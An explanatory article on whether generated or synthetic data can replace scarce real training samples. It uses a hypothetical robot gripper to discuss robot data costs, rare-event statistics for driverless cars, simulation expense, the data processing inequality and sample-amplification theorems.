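# Can AI systems escape a shortage of training samples by generating their own?

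## The argument that generated data needs the data it replaces

A machine-learning system acquires a skill by adjusting itself to examples. For some skills, examples are plentiful, as text and photographs are on the internet. For others, each example requires a physical test or a long computer simulation, so the budget limits how many there are. One proposed remedy is synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or program rather than observed in the world. But a model that can produce such data usually has to learn from the same scarce examples.

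### A gripper that is 99,000 trials short

In a hypothetical case, a company wants a robot gripper to pick up household objects, and its engineers estimate that the control software will need 100,000 trials to become reliable. Each trial requires a robot arm and a technician, so the company can run only 1,000. One engineer suggests training a second model on those 1,000 trials, using it to generate the other 99,000, and training the control software on all 100,000.

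Each trial is a *sample*, one observation that a model can learn from. It records the object, the angle and force of the grip, and whether the object stayed put. The samples come from a *distribution*, which is the whole range of situations the gripper can encounter, how often each occurs, and how it tends to turn out. The second model, which learns from existing samples to produce new ones, is the *generator*. The gripper's control software is the *learner*, the model that will train on the generator's output. In other settings, one model is both generator and learner.

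*Sample efficiency* is how well a system performs for a given number of samples. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls an algorithm sample efficient if it gets the most out of every sample. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) measures efficiency as one divided by the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a given score. The gripper's algorithm has an efficiency of 1/100,000, and an algorithm that became reliable after 50,000 trials would be twice as efficient. The company would need a hundredfold gain in sample efficiency to stay within budget through better learning alone.

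The engineer could also have proposed a *simulator*, a program that computes outcomes from rules written by people, such as the equations of friction and contact. Simulators can be slow, so engineers sometimes train a *surrogate*, a fast model that imitates the simulator. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset from gas turbine design containing 1,295 simulated combustors, each with six design parameters and three measures of performance. A surrogate would learn to predict the three measures from the six parameters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists the emulation of computationally demanding simulations among the recent successes of AI in science. A *world model* learns from data, without a rule-based simulator, to predict what follows an action. It can then stand in for the environment.

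Researchers have seriously made the engineer's proposal. *GAN Augmentation* (2018) investigated an early form of it, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Together they model the distribution behind a small training set, and images from the first network are then added to the set. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes world models as "data engines" for cases where real observations are expensive, dangerous or unevenly distributed. Its examples include DreamGen and GigaWorld-0, which synthesise robot movements and the actions that produce them as training material for robot controllers. In driving, similar generators supply the unusual road layouts and near-accidents that a vehicle fleet's logs rarely contain. If such a generator learned from the same logs, that raises the question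 of where it got its information about near-accidents.

### The argument in premises

In the following objection to the engineer's plan, N is the number of samples required and n is the number available.

1. The learner needs N samples to perform well enough.
2. Its owners can afford only n, which is far fewer.
3. A generator good enough to supply the rest must already contain what N samples would show, and nothing but samples of the task could have put it there.
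4. The generator has had only n samples to learn from.
5. Therefore it cannot supply the rest.

Premises 2 and 4 describe the budget. Premise 1 depends on the learning algorithm and could change with a better one. Premise 3 is the crucial one, and there is good reason to accept it in the gripper's case. Suppose one household object in 2,000 is a wet drinking glass. A run of 100,000 trials would include about 50 of them, but a run of 1,000 has roughly a 61% chance of including none. The generator can still put a wet glass into an invented trial, since describing a situation requires no real trial. But the company was paying to learn the outcome, and the generator has no evidence about that. It will fill in *held* or *dropped* anyway, and the learner will train on the answer as if it were a real observation.

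Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) formalize the objection in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*. A developer has a base dataset and wants the learner to do well on a target distribution. Augmentation succeeds only if the learner makes less error on that target than it would have made with the base data alone. When the generator's only source is the base dataset, they call the procedure "bootstrapped augmentation" and conclude that it cannot add new information about the target. They say it may still help by smoothing the learner's decision boundaries, though the studies they cite found at most modest gains over simple methods such as repeating the rarer examples. Their argument is strongest where the base data differ systematically from the target. If the company's 1,000 trials are representative of the kitchens where the gripper will work, smoothing might help, and premise 3 is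 to that extent too strong.

They also describe a circular problem in testing. The developer needs real samples from the target to find out whether the generated ones helped, but often turned to synthetic data because real samples were scarce. This problem is less severe than the first, because a few hundred samples can be enough to test a learner that would need thousands to train. The company could hold back 200 of its trials and see whether the extra 99,000 made the gripper better with cups and books, though those 200 would probably include no wet glass either.

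Practitioners report the kind of trouble premise 3 predicts. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) notes that more flexible generators often need more training data, and a survey by Cheung and co-authors (2023) points out that conventional generators typically assume large and diverse datasets. In specialised fields such as medical triage, where real images are few, *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that attempts to go beyond the training distribution often produced anatomically inconsistent images. Robotics has the same problem with world models. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), they require large amounts of data, but collecting data on real robots is laborious and costly. *PlayWorld* (2026) adds that the data must cover a broad range of situations and actions, which is hard to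 achieve with physical robots. Even the textbook case for learned models is conditional. According to *Learning to Play*, methods that learn a model of their environment often need fewer samples, provided that the model's predictions are good.

### Where the third premise could fail

None of this shows that the premise always holds. Its weak part is the second half, the claim that only samples of the task could have given the generator what it needs. In *Bootstrapping Language Models*, harsimony (2022) asked whether a language model could improve without limit by writing short stories and training on them. The pseudonymous commenter gwern replied with a more useful question, "where is new information coming from?" For the gripper, new information could come from at least four sources.

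It could come from the generator's built-in assumptions. If the generator assumes that a slightly different angle gives a slightly different result, then two trials at 30 and 40 degrees also give some information about 35. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) make this central to their account in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, which separates data that only disguises a collected dataset, for instance to protect privacy, from data that augments one and from data that a simulation produces with little or no collected data. The gripper plan augments a collected dataset, and they argue that this reduces the need for collected data only if the assumptions about the underlying reality are reliable. If they aren't, the enlarged dataset can be further from the truth than the small one. Grip on wet glass may well give way abruptly, and a generator that assumes smoothness would then produce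 thousands of trials with the same error.

There is some evidence against the rule that a model can never be better than its training data. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), a thesis on fast imitations of programs that solve physical equations, reports that the imitation is sometimes more accurate than the program that generated its training data. However, this finding concerns errors in the samples, and the gripper's problem is a shortage of samples.

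Information could also come from other data. A generator that had already learned from video of human hands lifting glasses would add information that the 1,000 trials do not contain. Kulynych and colleagues think that when augmentation works, outside sources like this are usually the reason. In one of their cases, a generator of medical images helped diagnostic models perform more evenly across patient groups and hospitals. It had learned from external image collections, which included unlabelled images from the place of use. Gwern warned in his reply that such knowledge is limited. A small language model became much better at French after training on a larger model's translations, mostly, he thought, because the training brought out French that it had already half learned. He expected this to work only once, since a model cannot work out the gender of a French noun it has never seen, however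 long it thinks.

A checker, meaning anything that can tell whether a generated sample is right, also changes the problem, because the generator no longer has to contain the answer. It only has to produce good samples often enough for the checker to find some worth keeping. The blogger dblalock argues that such filtering is the main reason training on generated text and code can work at all, and cites a system that solved far more programming puzzles when it trained only on solutions that ran correctly. The gripper has no such checker available. Somebody has to try an invented grip to find out whether it would hold, which takes as much work as the trial that generating the data was meant to save.

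The remaining possibility is to choose the samples better. N is the number of trials needed when they are drawn at random, and most of those would add little information. A thousand trials aimed at the doubtful cases might show much of what 100,000 random ones would. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a similar approach in robotics. The team explored their world model through a virtual-reality headset, looked for regions where it predicted badly, and collected more real data there. They also trained controllers to exploit the model's mistakes, then ran those controllers on the real robot to gather data about those mistakes. The new information still came from the robot, but the model's errors helped the team choose which data to collect.

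### Hartmann's essay and the replies

Christoph Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, applied the same circularity to AI as a whole to argue against the idea that it could improve itself explosively. The informal essay was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 May 2023 and contains no experiment. Hartmann has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, says he has little experience with AI alignment, and calls parts of his own reasoning hand-wavy.

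Hartmann starts from the idea that a brilliant person who grows up in the rainforest will become very good at identifying plants but will not suddenly discover quantum physics. More computing power does not help a system that has nothing new to learn from. He thinks an AI that tries to generate new knowledge itself will produce plenty of good hypotheses, but somebody then has to test them in the real world, which is slow. Running many copies of the AI in parallel would speed up the testing, though each copy would still have to wait for its own actions and measurements.

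Hartmann also writes that simulated data is "only as good as the assumptions we put into the simulation", so a self-driving car that trains in a simulator will not learn to anticipate situations that its programmers never thought of. Programs for Go, chess and StarCraft avoid this problem because they are tested in the same simulated world they trained in. A robot trained in a simulator has to deal with real friction when it moves to the physical world, and Hartmann says anyone who has tried this knows that the skill does not easily carry over.

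The contrast with Go is the essay's strongest point, but he goes too far in concluding that simulation is therefore limited by current human knowledge. People knew the rules of Go for centuries without playing it as well as a program now does, and the program found better play by working out what the rules imply. As gwern put it in the earlier discussion, all the complexity of Go is available to anyone who can query the simulator. Cofone and colleagues make a similar point about the laws of gravity, which can yield reliable data with hardly any observations. So simulation depends heavily on whether people have the domain's rules right, and they may have only rough rules for how a wet glass behaves between rubber fingers.

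The commenters mostly disputed a different premise. One of them, titotal, agreed with much of the essay but thought that current AI used data very inefficiently compared with people, which left room for better algorithms. Thomas Larsen argued that people learn from far fewer samples than language models do, which proves that more sample-efficient algorithms can exist. In the gripper example, this disputes premise 1, because nobody would need the generator if N could fall from 100,000 to 1,000.

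Hartmann conceded that his section on algorithms was the weakest and that somebody would probably find a better algorithm. But he doubted that quick human learning proved this, because evolution may have set up the human brain in advance, much as engineers pre-train a network before adapting it to a new task. Many animals, he noted, function from their first day with hardly any learning. If so, a child who learns to handle a cup after a few attempts is also drawing on its ancestors' very long history of handling other objects. Elsewhere in the discussion of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, he argued that unlimited computing power, with only the MNIST collection of handwritten digits to learn from, would not produce a result much better than the latest competition entry. When another commenter objected that the title needed far more compelling arguments than the essay gave, Hartmann granted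 that it was "a bit of a clickbait title".

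## What real tests and simulations cost

Shortages like the gripper company's arise partly because a physical test takes time, may break something and usually needs a person nearby. If the event of interest is rare, most tests also won't include it. A simulation avoids some of these problems but adds others.

### Time, damage and labour

A real robot arm can practise only as fast as its motors turn and objects fall. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training data for robots, lists a 2015 dataset of 50,000 attempts at grasping objects that took 700 hours, or about 50 seconds per attempt. At that pace, the gripper company's 100,000 trials would keep one arm running nonstop for about two months. Ten arms could finish in six days, so waiting time alone would not stop a company with enough money.

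Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, can need far more. NVIDIA's *The Challenges of Reinforcement Learning*, a lesson for robot developers, gives a figure of 10 million to 1 billion samples per training run, and developers may need dozens of runs. Each sample is presumably one step of movement, and a trial contains many steps. The robot arms in *FineART* (2026), a dataset of robot demonstrations, take 50 such steps a second. At that rate, 10 million samples would take about 56 hours, and a billion would take about 5,600. Two dozen runs of a billion samples each would take one robot about 15 years.

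Damage makes real tests more expensive. Early in training, a robot moves erratically and can break itself or hurt people nearby. NVIDIA notes that when a robot falls, somebody has to pick it up and set up the scene again. A failed trial therefore tends to be more expensive than a successful one, although failures are often what the robot most needs to learn from. Ye and colleagues list recordings of failure and recovery among the robot data that are still scarce. For the gripper company, each informative failure with a wet glass may mean replacing the glass.

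The largest expense is often labour. Many datasets rely on *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot throughout the task. For *FineART*, operators moved a pair of "leader" arms by hand while the robot's own arms copied them. They recorded 40,543 demonstrations of 151 tasks, totalling 1,718 hours. The total labour was well above that, because a second team then watched the recordings and described what happened, and a third team checked a sample of the descriptions.

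Some laboratories replace the operator with a script that the robot follows, as in the 2015 grasping dataset. According to Ye and colleagues, scripts work well when the workspace is tidy and the scene is easy to reset, but they produce less varied behaviour. A robot can also collect data using whatever skill it has learned so far, train on the results, and repeat. This resembles bootstrapping because the learner produces its own training data, but each outcome comes from a real object that the robot either lifted or dropped, so every round adds new information.

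### How much robot data exists

In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they call the largest open collection of teleoperated demonstrations. It contains 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks, such as folding boxes and taking credit cards out of wallets, and totals 3,553 hours, or about 95 seconds per demonstration on average. AgiBot World, a 2025 collection, has about 3,000 hours from a robot that costs $30,000. Allshire and colleagues chose a cheaper robot so that more laboratories could build on their work.

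Thousands of hours of training data still leave large gaps in skill. Before the release, Allshire and colleagues ran 50 real trials per task to compare six model designs trained on 7,000 hours of internal data. The best design completed the task of throwing plastic bottles into a bin in 73.5% of trials. No design turned all the mugs on a table right side up in more than 2% of trials. But data was not the only limit, since success rates rose when the team trained for longer and in larger batches.

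Companies report much larger collections. By late 2025, the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which presented the figure under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported more than half a million hours, about 140 times the size of ABC-130K.

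Generalist collected these hours from people wearing low-cost devices that recorded their hands during everyday activities, rather than by teleoperation, and the base model trained on no robot data. For each new task, Generalist then added about one hour of data from the robot. It reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, against 19% for a model without the earlier training. These are the company's own figures for a few repetitive tasks, and it says that other tasks it tried did not reach such rates. Better training methods also contributed, so the data explains only part of the improvement.

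If the figures are right, Generalist overcame the shortage of robot samples by recording a cheaper kind of real sample. This is the use of other data described in the previous section, and it still required half a million hours of human activity. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, doubts that more recordings will be enough. He writes that even millions of hours of demonstrations do not let robots perform complex, open-ended tasks, while a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. He thinks the main problem is that the models learn inefficiently, which returns to premise 1.

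### Rare events and the 3/p rule

More money and better equipment help less when the event of interest almost never happens. Suppose the company wants to show that its gripper drops fewer than a certain share, p, of the objects it picks up. If the true drop rate were p, the chance of n trials in a row without a drop would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials for such a lucky run to have only a 5% chance:

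(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is about 3/p. After 1,000 trials without a drop, the company could claim a drop rate below 0.3%. With one drop in those trials, n would have to be about 4.7/p, and the company could claim only a rate below 0.47%. The calculation also assumes that conditions in the trials resemble those in the kitchens where the gripper will work.

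The same formula gives the number of trials needed to see a rare event at least once. In the earlier example, one object in 2,000 was a wet glass, so the company would need about 6,000 random trials for a 95% chance of including at least one. A single trial with a wet glass would teach the gripper very little about handling them.

Road deaths are the best-known case. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, started from the American death rate in 2013 of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the formula above, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

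That is a lower limit, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that to estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until crashes involving it had killed about 96 people. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. There were 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough.

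The mileage needed to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers depends on how much safer they are. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that this and similar estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters little for the RAND figure, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still have about 44 deaths in 5 billion miles, and RAND's Kalra and Paddock accept the approximation above 30 deaths. It matters more for a fleet safe enough to have only a few deaths.

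Ten years after the RAND study, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost reached the study's lower figure of 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. An earlier update put its driving at more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million soon afterwards. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's view that driving such distances *before* selling the technology was impossible, because Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying customers.

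Those miles also don't provide the proof that the formula describes. The formula requires 275 million miles without a death, but Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, and its figures imply about three in the combined category. The comparison with the national death rate is also loose, since that rate includes freeways, motorcycles and snow, while Waymo's own comparison covers surface streets in cities with hardly any snow. Waymo has also changed its software over the years, so the miles do not all test the same version.

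The evidence is much stronger for more frequent outcomes. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The company compiled these numbers itself, but it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. The difference is large enough that a few hundred million miles give a clear result. Waymo would still need about 40 years at 4 million miles a week to estimate its death rate to within 20%, if that rate matched that of human drivers.

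A generator would not shorten this wait by itself, because an invented crash gives no information about how often real ones occur.

### Why simulation is not free

A simulator doesn't need a technician or break real objects. Ye and colleagues write that once engineers have built the objects and the scene, it can produce robot data in parallel at negligible extra cost. This holds for simulations simple enough to run quickly, but where accuracy matters, the computing time for each sample can be very expensive.

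A simulation of air flowing through a turbine divides the space into small cells. If engineers halve the width of each cell, they need eight times as many cells. They usually have to halve the time step as well, so the calculation takes about 16 times as long. With larger cells the simulation runs faster but misses small eddies, and any surrogate trained on the results will miss them too.

Chemistry has a similar problem. Many chemists use *density functional theory* (DFT), a method that calculates a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from the density of its electrons. The computing time rises roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with ten times as many electrons takes about a thousand times as long.

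Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) built the dataset described in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* to train fast surrogates for density functional theory (DFT). They say a suitable dataset was lacking because making one required too much computation. Theirs contains more than 140 million DFT calculations, for structures of up to 350 atoms. It took 6.6 billion core-hours, where a core-hour is one hour of work by one processor core. That is about 47 core-hours per calculation, and a single core would have needed about 750,000 years. Meta, which led the project, ran nearly all of the calculations on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

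Even with this budget, Levine and colleagues had to compromise. They chose one of the most accurate versions of DFT but ruled out a consistently more accurate class of methods, which would have taken too much computation. They also had to choose how finely to space the grid of points on which the program does part of its work. With the usual settings, the energies and forces disagreed slightly, but by enough to matter compared with the errors of the best surrogates. The team therefore used a finer grid, which took more computation. A surrogate trained on results from the coarser grid would have learned their errors too.

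The project also used learned models without training on their predictions. The team trained three surrogates on about half of the data and used them to simulate how atoms move. It then picked some of the resulting arrangements and ran the full DFT calculation on each. The surrogates helped find new cases, including ones where they might be wrong, but each training answer still required a full DFT calculation.

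Particle physicists expect to need more simulation than their computers can run. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they compare recorded collisions with simulated ones to test whether current theory explains the measurements. The simulation follows each collision from the first contact between the particles' constituents, through the sprays of new particles that emerge, to the signals in the detector. In *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) say the simulation needs so much computing because it follows the underlying physics so closely.

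An upgrade will increase the collision data by another factor of ten over the next decade. If the simulated set doesn't grow with it, random error in the simulation will limit how precisely physicists can compare the two, and the extra measurements will be partly wasted. Physicists need four times as many simulated collisions to halve that error. They also need each one to be more precise. Bahl and colleagues conclude that the demand exceeds the computing budget "by a significant factor", so physicists are testing fast surrogates.

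### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can also be inaccurate, however much computing time it gets. Hartmann described the resulting loss of performance in robots, which engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*. Ye and colleagues write that robot data should capture contact, friction, the give of soft materials, sensor noise and motor delays, among other things. A simulator only approximates these. The gripper might learn to hold a simulated glass with just enough force, then drop a real one because its rubber fingers are more slippery when wet.

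To correct the friction value, engineers have to measure how well wet rubber grips glass. They can also vary the friction at random during training, so that the gripper learns to cope with a range of values. This makes an exact measurement less important, but the range must include the real value, and engineers need some real evidence to choose the range. After either correction, only real trials can show whether the skill carries over.

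Allshire and colleagues combined real and simulated data for a more modest purpose. They wanted a simulator that could predict which designs would do well on a physical robot, because testing every design on one was too expensive. People operated simulated robots for 400 hours to produce the extra data, so even the simulated samples required human labour. The team then trained models on both kinds of data and found that scores in the simulator tracked scores on the real robot. Other laboratories can now compare designs without owning the robot. The team still needed real tests to establish the match, and it released more than 100 hours of them.

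A good simulator could replace most of the gripper company's missing 99,000 trials, but the company would still need real trials to measure friction and test the result.

The following table compares the costs. Where a source does not say how many samples a task requires, it gives the number collected.

| Domain | One sample | Cost or time per sample | Number needed or collected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
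| Scripted robot grasping | One attempt | About 50 seconds | 50,000 collected | Ye and colleagues |
| Robot learning by trial and error | One step of movement | 0.02 seconds at 50 steps a second, plus resets and repairs | 10 million to 1 billion per training run | NVIDIA |
| Teleoperated robots | One demonstration | About 95 seconds of an operator's time, plus resets | 134,806 collected | Allshire and colleagues |
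| Wearable recordings of people | One hour of activity | One hour of a person's time | Over 500,000 collected | Generalist |
| Road deaths | One mile | 2.4 minutes at 25 miles an hour | 275 million without a death to match the human rate; 8.8 billion to estimate it within 20% | Kalra and Paddock |
| Molecular chemistry | One DFT calculation | About 47 core-hours | Over 140 million computed | Levine and colleagues |
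| Particle physics | One simulated collision | Rises with the precision required | Roughly ten times today's number | Bahl and colleagues |

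## What a generator can add to its training samples, in theory

Kulynych and colleagues concluded that a generator whose only source is the base dataset cannot add information about the target. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem about *mutual information*, supports this conclusion. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

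### The data processing inequality

Let T be the truth about a task, such as how well rubber fingers hold each household object. D is the set of real samples, M is the generator trained on them, and D′ is the generator's output. If the generator learned from nothing else, each step depends on the truth only through the step before:

T → D → M → D′

The theorem then states that

I(T; D′) ≤ I(T; D),

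where I stands for mutual information. The generated samples reveal at most as much about the truth as the real ones did.

The proof adds up what D and D′ together reveal about T in two ways. The first starts with what D reveals and adds whatever D′ reveals beyond it. That extra term is zero, because the generator made D′ from D and random numbers. The engineer's plan to train on real and generated trials together therefore provides exactly as much information about T as the real trials alone. The second starts with what D′ reveals and adds whatever D reveals beyond it, which is the information the generator lost. Since the two totals are equal, D′ alone reveals what D reveals, minus that loss. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives a version of the proof for any trained model.

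Suppose the gripper's rubber drops wet glasses either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and the company considers both equally likely. It runs one trial and the glass falls, so the probability that the rubber is slippery rises to 80%. On average, such a trial provides about 0.28 bits of information. A generator that has seen only this drop may produce 10,000 more drops. Anyone who mistook those for real trials would feel certain that the rubber was slippery, but the correct probability would still be 80%.

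*Fisher information* measures how precisely data determine an unknown number, such as a drop rate, and it sets a minimum for the variance of any estimate that is right on average. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) proves that generated samples add no Fisher information to the sample they came from. Given the real samples, the probability of the generated ones does not depend on the drop rate, so they add no evidence for one drop rate over another.

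If the company sees 100 drops in 1,000 trials, its estimate is 10%, with a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If it adds 99,000 generated trials with the same drop rate, the textbook formula gives about 0.095 points. The reported error has shrunk, but the estimate is no closer to the truth. Dale and colleagues compare this to a standard statistical technique that draws repeatedly from a dataset to judge how uncertain an estimate is. Drawing more often doesn't make the estimate itself more precise.

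### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how much can be learned from the data, but a particular learner may learn less. The objection to the engineer's plan therefore holds only if the learner already used everything in its 1,000 trials. If it missed much of what was there, generated trials might help.

The theorem also has a condition, that nothing else related to the truth enters the chain. Li and colleagues work out what happens when something does. They call it an external signal, S, and the limit becomes

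I(T; D) + I(T; S | D),

where the second term is what the signal reveals to someone who already has the samples. A fresh measurement is such a signal, and so is a checker's verdict on a generated sample. A verdict of pass or fail provides at most one bit, and less if the result was easy to predict. The generator's random numbers provide variety for the checker to choose from, but no information about the truth.

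The signal has to remain independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a model that judged whether answers met a user's requirements, without being given a list of those requirements. When they repeatedly trained it on its own judgements, it accepted fewer answers each time and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the answers had not changed. Li and colleagues regard model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train on earlier models' output, as the predicted result of such a closed loop. The inequality alone allows the information to stay the same, but limited sampling and imperfect training cause the loss, as they also note.

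Built-in assumptions are another source, because somebody had that information before collecting D. Dale and colleagues think augmentation is best understood as a way of putting such knowledge into a model. For example, a designer can add copies of each photograph turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so that a classifier does not learn to recognise the sky by its position at the top. The designer already knew that turning a picture does not change what it shows, and the copies are a simple way to supply that assumption to a classifier that lacked it. Dale and colleagues warn that each such assumption needs its own justification and that no ready-made generator suits every task.

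*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Fisher information. Generated samples cannot improve an estimate that is right on average, so any benefit must come from bias, meaning a pull towards the generator's built-in assumptions. Bias can make an estimate more accurate. For example, if the gripper drops a new kind of mug in all three trials, the raw estimate of its drop rate for such mugs is 100%. An estimate pulled towards the drop rate for other mugs will probably be closer to the truth if the new mug resembles them.

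### Sample amplification

*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program can sometimes convincingly enlarge a dataset that is too small to learn from. This theorem can look like an exception to the preceding argument.

The task can be described as a game between an *amplifier* and a *verifier*. The amplifier receives n real samples from a distribution it does not know and must return a larger set of m. The verifier knows the true distribution and has unlimited computing power, but has not seen the original n samples. It must accept a set of m real samples at least three quarters of the time. The amplifier succeeds if every such verifier accepts the amplifier's set at least two thirds of the time.

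The first example is a coin with an unknown bias. The amplifier takes n flips, calculates the share of heads, simulates extra flips using that share as the probability of heads, and shuffles old and new together. The verifier then can't learn anything from the order, so it can only look at the total number of heads.

It is hard to detect 100 simulated flips added to 1,000 real flips of a coin that happens to be fair. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 16.6 in 1,100 real flips and 18.1 in the amplified set of 1,000 real and 100 simulated flips. The amplified set varies more because any accidental surplus of heads in the first 1,000 flips also affects the simulated ones. Even the best verifier would accept real sets only about four percentage points more often than amplified ones.

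The engineer's plan would be like adding 99,000 simulated flips to 1,000 real ones, which is easy to detect. The standard deviation of the number of heads would be 158 for real flips and about 1,590 for the amplified set. A verifier could reject any set with more than 316 heads above or below the expected number. It would accept about 95% of the real sets and 16% of the amplified ones. Axelrod and colleagues prove that no method can amplify by such a large factor without being detected. If one could, anyone could use it on 1,000 flips to estimate the bias more accurately than 1,000 flips allow.

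The main results concern cases where the amplifier has much less information. Suppose there are k equally common kinds of household object, and the amplifier is not given a list of them. It would need a number of samples proportional to k to learn the distribution, but it needs only a number proportional to √k to add one convincing sample.

The explanation is the birthday paradox, the fact that 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With 10,000 kinds of object, a random set of 300 contains about 4.5 matching pairs on average, and that number often varies by about two. The amplifier can therefore duplicate one of its objects, shuffle the set and return 301, because one extra match does not look suspicious.

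For any distribution over at most k outcomes, the largest set an amplifier can return from n samples is

n + Θ(n/√k),

where Θ means "proportional to, apart from a constant factor". If that constant is ignored, 1,000 trials with 10,000 kinds of object could grow by about 10. A verifier can detect a larger increase by counting how many different objects the set contains, since the amplifier cannot invent a kind it has never seen without risking one that does not exist.

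Axelrod and colleagues found a similar limit for samples of d measurements, each following a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown mean. Learning the distribution takes a number of samples proportional to d. Amplification becomes possible at about √d samples and can turn n samples into as many as n + Θ(n/√d).

The best method in this case is for the amplifier to draw new samples around the average of the old ones, then shift the old ones slightly to hide the connection. If it has to leave the real samples unchanged, it needs many more of them before it can add even one. Altering real measurements helps in the game, but it would be a strange way to prepare training data.

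*On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) later extended the limit of about n/√d extra samples to essentially all distributions whose d parts vary independently. If the measurements follow bell curves but their spreads and correlations are also unknown, the limit drops to about n/d. With 1,000 samples of 100 measurements each, the limit is about 100 extra samples in the first case and about 10 in the second, again ignoring constants.

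Bansal, Caro and Mahajan (2026) prove in *Cloning is as Hard as Learning for Stabilizer States* that amplification is no easier than learning for *parity functions*. For example, a lamp with 20 switches might light when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are up. Each sample records a random setting of the switches and whether the lamp was on. An amplifier can combine two samples into a third with the correct answer, but that answer already follows from the first two.

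Twenty random samples are enough to identify the secret group about 29% of the time, but 19 are never enough. An amplifier that could turn 19 samples into a convincing 20 would have to add information that the 19 don't contain. Bansal and colleagues show that when an amplifier starts with fewer than 20 samples, some verifier will accept real sets at least 14 percentage points more often than amplified ones.

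### Why amplification does not rescue the learner

Axelrod and colleagues write that amplification adds no new information to the original data, and that it becomes equivalent to learning if the verifier sees the original samples. A verifier that had the original 300 objects would immediately recognize the 301st as a copy. The gripper company is in the same position as this verifier, because it already has its real trials.

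They do see a possible use for amplification in training. A learner usually receives old and new samples mixed together and treats them alike, much like the verifier in the game. If the enlarged set is nearly indistinguishable from a real set of the same size, any learner will do about as well with it as with real data. This guarantee covers only the small increases described above. A learner that made the best possible use of its n samples would not benefit even from those, since it could have run the amplifier itself.

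A less efficient method can benefit from generated samples, as a toy example in the 2019 paper shows. The task was to estimate how much of the variation in some quantity a linear formula leaves unexplained. The standard estimate is erratic when there are barely more samples than variables in the formula. Axelrod and colleagues fitted a formula to the real samples, used it to generate two more, and applied the standard method to the enlarged set, which reduced its average error. The two extra samples helped the method make better use of information already in the data.

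### The amplification factor

The verifier's test is stricter than most applications require. A physicist may not care whether a generated dataset could pass for a real one, as long as it gives an accurate answer to a particular question. For this purpose, Bahl and colleagues define an *amplification factor*:

G = n_equiv / n_train.

Here n_train is the number of real samples used to train the generator, and n_equiv is the number of real samples that would answer a given question with the same error as an unlimited number of generated ones. If G is 10, a generator trained on 1,000 real samples is as useful for that question as 10,000 real samples. If G is below 1, the training samples alone would give a smaller error than the generator.

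They illustrate it with a case simple enough to calculate by hand. The true distribution is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a width (standard deviation) of 1. The generator is also a bell curve, with its width fixed at 1 and its mean estimated from 1,000 samples. The task is to estimate the share of values between 0 and 0.5, which is 19.1% in the true distribution.

One way to estimate the share is to count how many of the 1,000 samples fall in the interval. The typical error is then √(0.155/1,000), or about 1.24 percentage points, where 0.155 is the true share times one minus that share.

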